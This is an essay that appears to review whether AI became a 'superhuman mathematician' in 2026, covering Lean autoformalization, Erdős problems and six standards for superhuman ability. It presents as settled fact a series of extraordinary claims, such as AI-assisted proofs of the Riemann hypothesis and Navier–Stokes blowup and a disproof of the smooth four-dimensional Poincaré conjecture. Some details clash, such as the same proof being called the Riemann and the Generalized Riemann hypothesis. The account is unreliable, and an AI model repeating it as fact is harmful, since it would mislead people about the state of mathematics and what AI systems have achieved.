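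Math Inc then turned to Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in eight dimensions, which had won her a Fields Medal. People were again involved in the formalization, and Castelvecchi (2026) writes in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the company's translator helped to speed it up.

A smaller case is better evidence about whether formalization was the route. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve problem #1196 of the more than 1,000 left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto then had Math Inc's software formalize and certify the solution automatically. *LeanMarathon* (2026) credits the formalization to Gauss. So a general-purpose chatbot found the solution in prose, and Szegedy's company certified it afterward.

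Harmonic has ended up doing similar work. Liu reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems and Harmonic's Aristotle formalized them in Lean. The problems were easy by research standards, and some turned out to have been solved before. But the proofs came from the same generation of OpenAI models that was formalizing topology for Urban. It seems more likely that general progress in language models made them better at both finding proofs and formalizing them than that one skill led to the other.

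### Training data, discovery and checking

Formalization can be the route to a superhuman AI mathematician only if it is a source of mathematical ability. It could be one by supplying training data or by guiding the search for new proofs.

There is a strong case that autoformalization mattered as a source of training data for specialized provers. AlphaProof learned from tens of millions of autoformalized statements, and Aristotle's training also depended on autoformalization. Much less is known about the general-purpose models. Luong and Lockhart say only that DeepMind used new reinforcement learning methods that could draw on more "theorem-proving data", among other kinds, and gave the model a collection of good solutions and some hints on approaching IMO problems. "Theorem-proving data" could mean AlphaProof's Lean proofs, proofs in prose, or both. Harmonic's paper describes OpenAI's system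 only as a general-purpose reasoning model, so it is also unclear whether that system was trained on formal proofs.

There is some reason to suspect that formal proofs play a part. Reinforcement learning needs an automatic score, and Chen and Jiang explain that Lean provides a reliable one for proofs, while a model that judges prose is less reliable. But they also describe a much simpler score that requires no formalization, based on whether the model gets the right answer to a numerical problem. A company could measure the contribution of formal data by training the same model with and without it. DeepMind's account of its 2025 result includes no such comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much, if at all, Lean contributed to Deep Think.

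The best evidence that formalization can help find new results comes from AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system whose agents write their proofs in Lean and use its feedback as they work. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the system solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems on its own, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that the system also proved 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

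Discovery also works without Lean. Aletheia, a DeepMind agent that writes and revises proofs in prose, solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700, by Liu's account. Nexus had a higher success rate, but the two figures aren't really comparable. Nexus attempted only problems that already had a formal statement, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that the "open" labels in the Aletheia study came from a database and had not been confirmed for each problem.

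A person can also check the proofs. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about whether a widely used optimization method always converges. The model kept producing wrong proofs. Ryu told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, that he picked out the correct steps, fed them back and tried again, and that he solved a simplified case after about 12 hours of work. This loop of guessing and checking is much like AlphaProof's, except that a mathematician does the checking instead of Lean. It suggests that discovery needs reliable feedback of some kind, and that Lean's advantage is being able to keep checking indefinitely.

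Even in Nexus, much of the ability seems to come from general-purpose models. According to Aarhus University, the strongest systems, both formal and informal, now run on models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro. AlphaProof, the part trained the way Szegedy had in mind, is a tool that the full version of Nexus can call. Gaps in Mathlib also limit where a formal system can work. In May 2026 Thang Luong, who heads a mathematical reasoning team at DeepMind, told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize" and that the rest need natural language.

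Checking finished proofs is the role for formalization with the most evidence behind it, but it lends the least support to the claim that formalization was the route. Castelvecchi reports that when models check each other's prose proofs, they miss many errors and flag some that don't exist. Liu gives an example from number theory in which three leading models reviewed a manuscript for 12 rounds and found nothing wrong, before a specialized checker, also working in prose, found an error. With Lean, people need to check only that the theorem is the intended one. The Nexus developers, quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, suggest using formal verification to decide which proofs deserve a person's time.

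Events also did not follow the order Szegedy gave in 2026, in which machines first overtake people at formalizing and then start creating proofs from scratch. General-purpose models were writing original Olympiad proofs in prose by July 2025, months before Urban's agents formalized their textbook. On the public evidence, autoformalization was one workable route to strong mathematical ability, but models that relied on prose did at least as well with no visible need for it.

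That judgement is safest for short proofs. In May 2026, according to Castelvecchi, models could write proofs of three or four pages at most, which a human expert can check. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working with Claude. He released it as a Lean formalization of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Nobody could referee a formalization that long by reading it. Lean may have guided the search for the proof as well as certifying the result, in which case Szegedy's route would deserve more of the credit, but the released files don't show whether it did.

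## What counts as a superhuman mathematician, and whether AI became one in 2026

In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. On the simplest reading of Szegedy's level claim, this makes Claude a superhuman mathematician, because no human mathematician had managed it. But Alpöge is a mathematician and guided the work for months, nobody fully understands the proof yet, and Bernhard Riemann posed the problem. How much these facts count against the prediction depends on which of at least six standards defines "superhuman mathematician".

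### Six standards

In the version of Szegedy's prediction that Roberts reported in 2023, AI has to match or exceed the best mathematicians at solving problems. Michael Harris, the Columbia University mathematician who writes Silicon Reckoner, had already objected that it was unclear which humans "human level" referred to, and had to guess that Szegedy meant Fields medallists. Even that standard is ambiguous because medallists specialize. A system could surpass the best living number theorist at number theory and still be worse than a good geometer at geometry.

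*Science News* described superhuman intelligence as the ability to solve problems that humans can't. Nobody can show that humans would never have solved a given problem, so in practice this has to mean problems that mathematicians have tried hard to solve and failed.

Another possible measure is quantity, by which AI becomes superhuman once it has proved more theorems than people have. Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, is said to have proposed this. Margaret Harris's report on one of his talks, *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (2025), gives the reasoning behind the definition but not the definition itself. Arora called AI "basically tireless" and expects it eventually to pose questions, prove the answers, and write and review the papers.

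Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, set a much higher standard in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a short post written after the 2025 IMO. He defined "vastly superhuman" AI as able to formally prove or refute, within hours, any statement that a person could settle in prose with about a decade of work. He thought such an AI plausible in four to eight years. A system could miss this standard in 2026 and still be superhuman in a weaker sense.

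In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. Litt would judge the quality. He later added, in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, that the cost had to be comparable to that of human experts. Requiring autonomy makes the bet stricter than a $100,000 prize that the MIT professor Edward Fredkin's foundation set up in 1983, which also called for a theorem of the highest quality but required the computer to play only a "major role" in proving it.

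The last standard is asking good questions and building theories. Litt asked whether a model could make an interesting new definition, or invent something like the scheme, a concept that much of modern geometry depends on. Jean-Michel Kantor, a Paris colleague of Michael Harris, posed a similar challenge when he asked whether a computer could come up with the idea of the Poincaré conjecture. Szegedy never promised this, and has said since 2019 that people would go on choosing the questions, so his forecast could be right even if AI fails to meet this standard.

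### The open problems AI settled

In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than n. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, credits the disproof to the model and mentions no human contribution.

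Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 followed in July with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested. The counterexample was easy to check and was verified in Lean by the next morning. But Mathew felt that an explanation was missing, and told Roytburg that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

On 1 August OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems. Litt, who thought the questions "pretty interesting", conceded his bet within days.

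In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", so that the equations break down. OpenAI showed that it can. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), an unreleased model solved it in 88 hours using 10,000 agents.

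How much of the credit belongs to people is disputed. Howlett explains in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working on a way to cause a blowup by applying a suitable outside force to the fluid. In August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, used the idea to prove a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI denied Buckmaster's allegation that it heard about this work and then finished the job with a single prompt.

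In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even without an outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) notes that they used AI heavily and that the proof follows one of the paths experts had expected.

OpenAI's October release is the best evidence of what a model can do without expert guidance. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

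*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. It described another 27% as solutions of special cases. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in research at this level.

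The model solved six percent of the problems, all of which had been open. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the solutions as "Fields Medal level". One is about polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the corresponding fact about whole-number solutions since 1970.

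Another October result was a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that these all equal 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none is above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out values below 1/8. Earlier results had excluded only thin regions near 0 and 1 that narrow as the imaginary part grows. The zeros determine how far the count of primes can differ from its predicted value. For primes up to 10¹⁶, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of very roughly 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis would reduce this to about 10⁸.

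OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more computing than the average. The methods were less novel than the theorem. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together.

Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis superseded it six weeks later, but with far more human involvement. According to a *Quanta* report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge's proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas OpenAI used single prompts. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released it in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement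 of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but have no matching that is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of matching with the function y = x³. The function is smooth and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous, but the inverse is not smooth at zero because its tangent there is vertical.

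OpenAI attributes all six papers to the model. They contain two proofs, and Lean has checked the one that uses objects called monopoles. The Lean proof covers a single exotic sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but not the papers' further result that there are infinitely many. The other proof uses tools called lasagna modules, which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). The model produced this second proof by following a research programme that people had laid out.

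### Remaining limits

Buzzard made two criticisms of AI in July, and later results have made one of them outdated. He told Roytburg that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof with hundreds of steps, because models tend to fill gaps with plausible text. Less than three months later, OpenAI's model had written its 199-page paper on the zeta function, and the proof had passed Lean's checks.

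Buzzard also complained that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the ones they ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. That complaint still holds. People posed every famous problem described above. Kantor had doubted that AI would ever come up with either the Poincaré conjecture or its proof. AI has now settled the smooth version for four-dimensional spheres, but people posed that question.

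AI still fails on most of the problems people have posed. In October, OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on more than 3,600 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, though people had failed to solve these too. The First Proof test in June compared AI with mathematicians more directly, using research-level problems. Husain reports in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that leading models fell short of top mathematicians. That test came before Astra's August results and everything after them, so it is better evidence of how recent the change is than of how AI compared with mathematicians in December.

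Litt gave a broader reason for caution in August. The models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". He had wrongly assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any other. He thinks the models still lack many human skills but make up for it with abilities no person has, especially the breadth of their knowledge. The October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, so the share of mathematicians' work that models do well has probably grown since August.

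Many mathematicians are concerned less about what AI can prove than about what people learn from it. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which he said the Riemann proof "doesn't answer at all". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, since a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is, but thought it would take years to distil the ideas.

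An early attempt by Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows how much is left to do. In his 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, he explains how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further statements that he does not fully prove.

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view that proofs were only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Tao (2026) had warned in September that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. These are serious worries about the future of mathematics, but Szegedy's prediction was about solving problems, and they aren't evidence that AI is worse than people at that.

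### Judging the level claim

AI has clearly solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. The remaining objection is that people helped. This is somewhat convincing for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, but much less so for the October results that came from a single prompt.

Whether AI matches the best mathematicians is harder to establish. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and go have been. But Deep Blue won under rules that both sides had accepted beforehand, and nobody has arranged such a match in mathematics since the models improved in August. The best available comparison is the record of problems settled. OpenAI's systems alone settled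 more major problems between August and December than any mathematician could expect to settle in a career. That meets the standard for solving problems overall, though perhaps not in every field.

AI may have overtaken experts at finding mistakes too. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying Masullo's proof closely for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

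Whether AI meets the quantity standard depends on what counts as a theorem. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, a tiny number compared with what people have published over centuries. But Rubinstein's check of the Riemann proof covered 1,484,729 formal declarations, including definitions and material from Mathlib as well as theorems. If every small lemma counts, machines could soon overtake people by proving results of no interest to anyone, but they are still far behind on any count of results worth publishing.

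AI also falls short of Hilton's standard. Three hours per result is close to the speed he had in mind, but his standard also requires an AI to settle every problem that a person could settle in ten years. At least one of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to settle was very likely within that reach. Most of the October results also lacked a complete Lean proof at release. Navier–Stokes took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about a century of computing for a single agent if all of them ran throughout.

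When Litt conceded his bet, he said that AI had not yet produced a paper of the required quality but would do so very soon. The October paper on the zeta function is in number theory, and its theorem would very likely qualify it. Litt could still object if the paper's cost or exposition fell short, but he has already conceded.

Neither Szegedy nor Chollet appears to have said publicly who won their bet. Its terms aren't public, and its deadline may be the end of December. Szegedy has a strong case if "superhuman mathematician" meant solving problems better than humans do, but Chollet has a strong case if it also meant judging better which problems matter.

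| Standard | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the best people at solving problems | Met overall, disputed for some fields | More major problems settled in months than a mathematician could expect to settle in a career |
| Solving problems people had failed to solve | Met | Riemann, Navier–Stokes, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and many others |
| Proving more theorems than people have | Not met | Hundreds of papers against centuries of human work |
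| Settling within hours what a person could prove in ten years | Not met | No result on about nine in ten of the problems posed in October |
| Writing papers as good as the year's best | Very likely met | Litt conceded in August, and the zeta-function paper followed in October |
| Posing good questions and building theories | Not met | People posed all the famous problems that AI settled |
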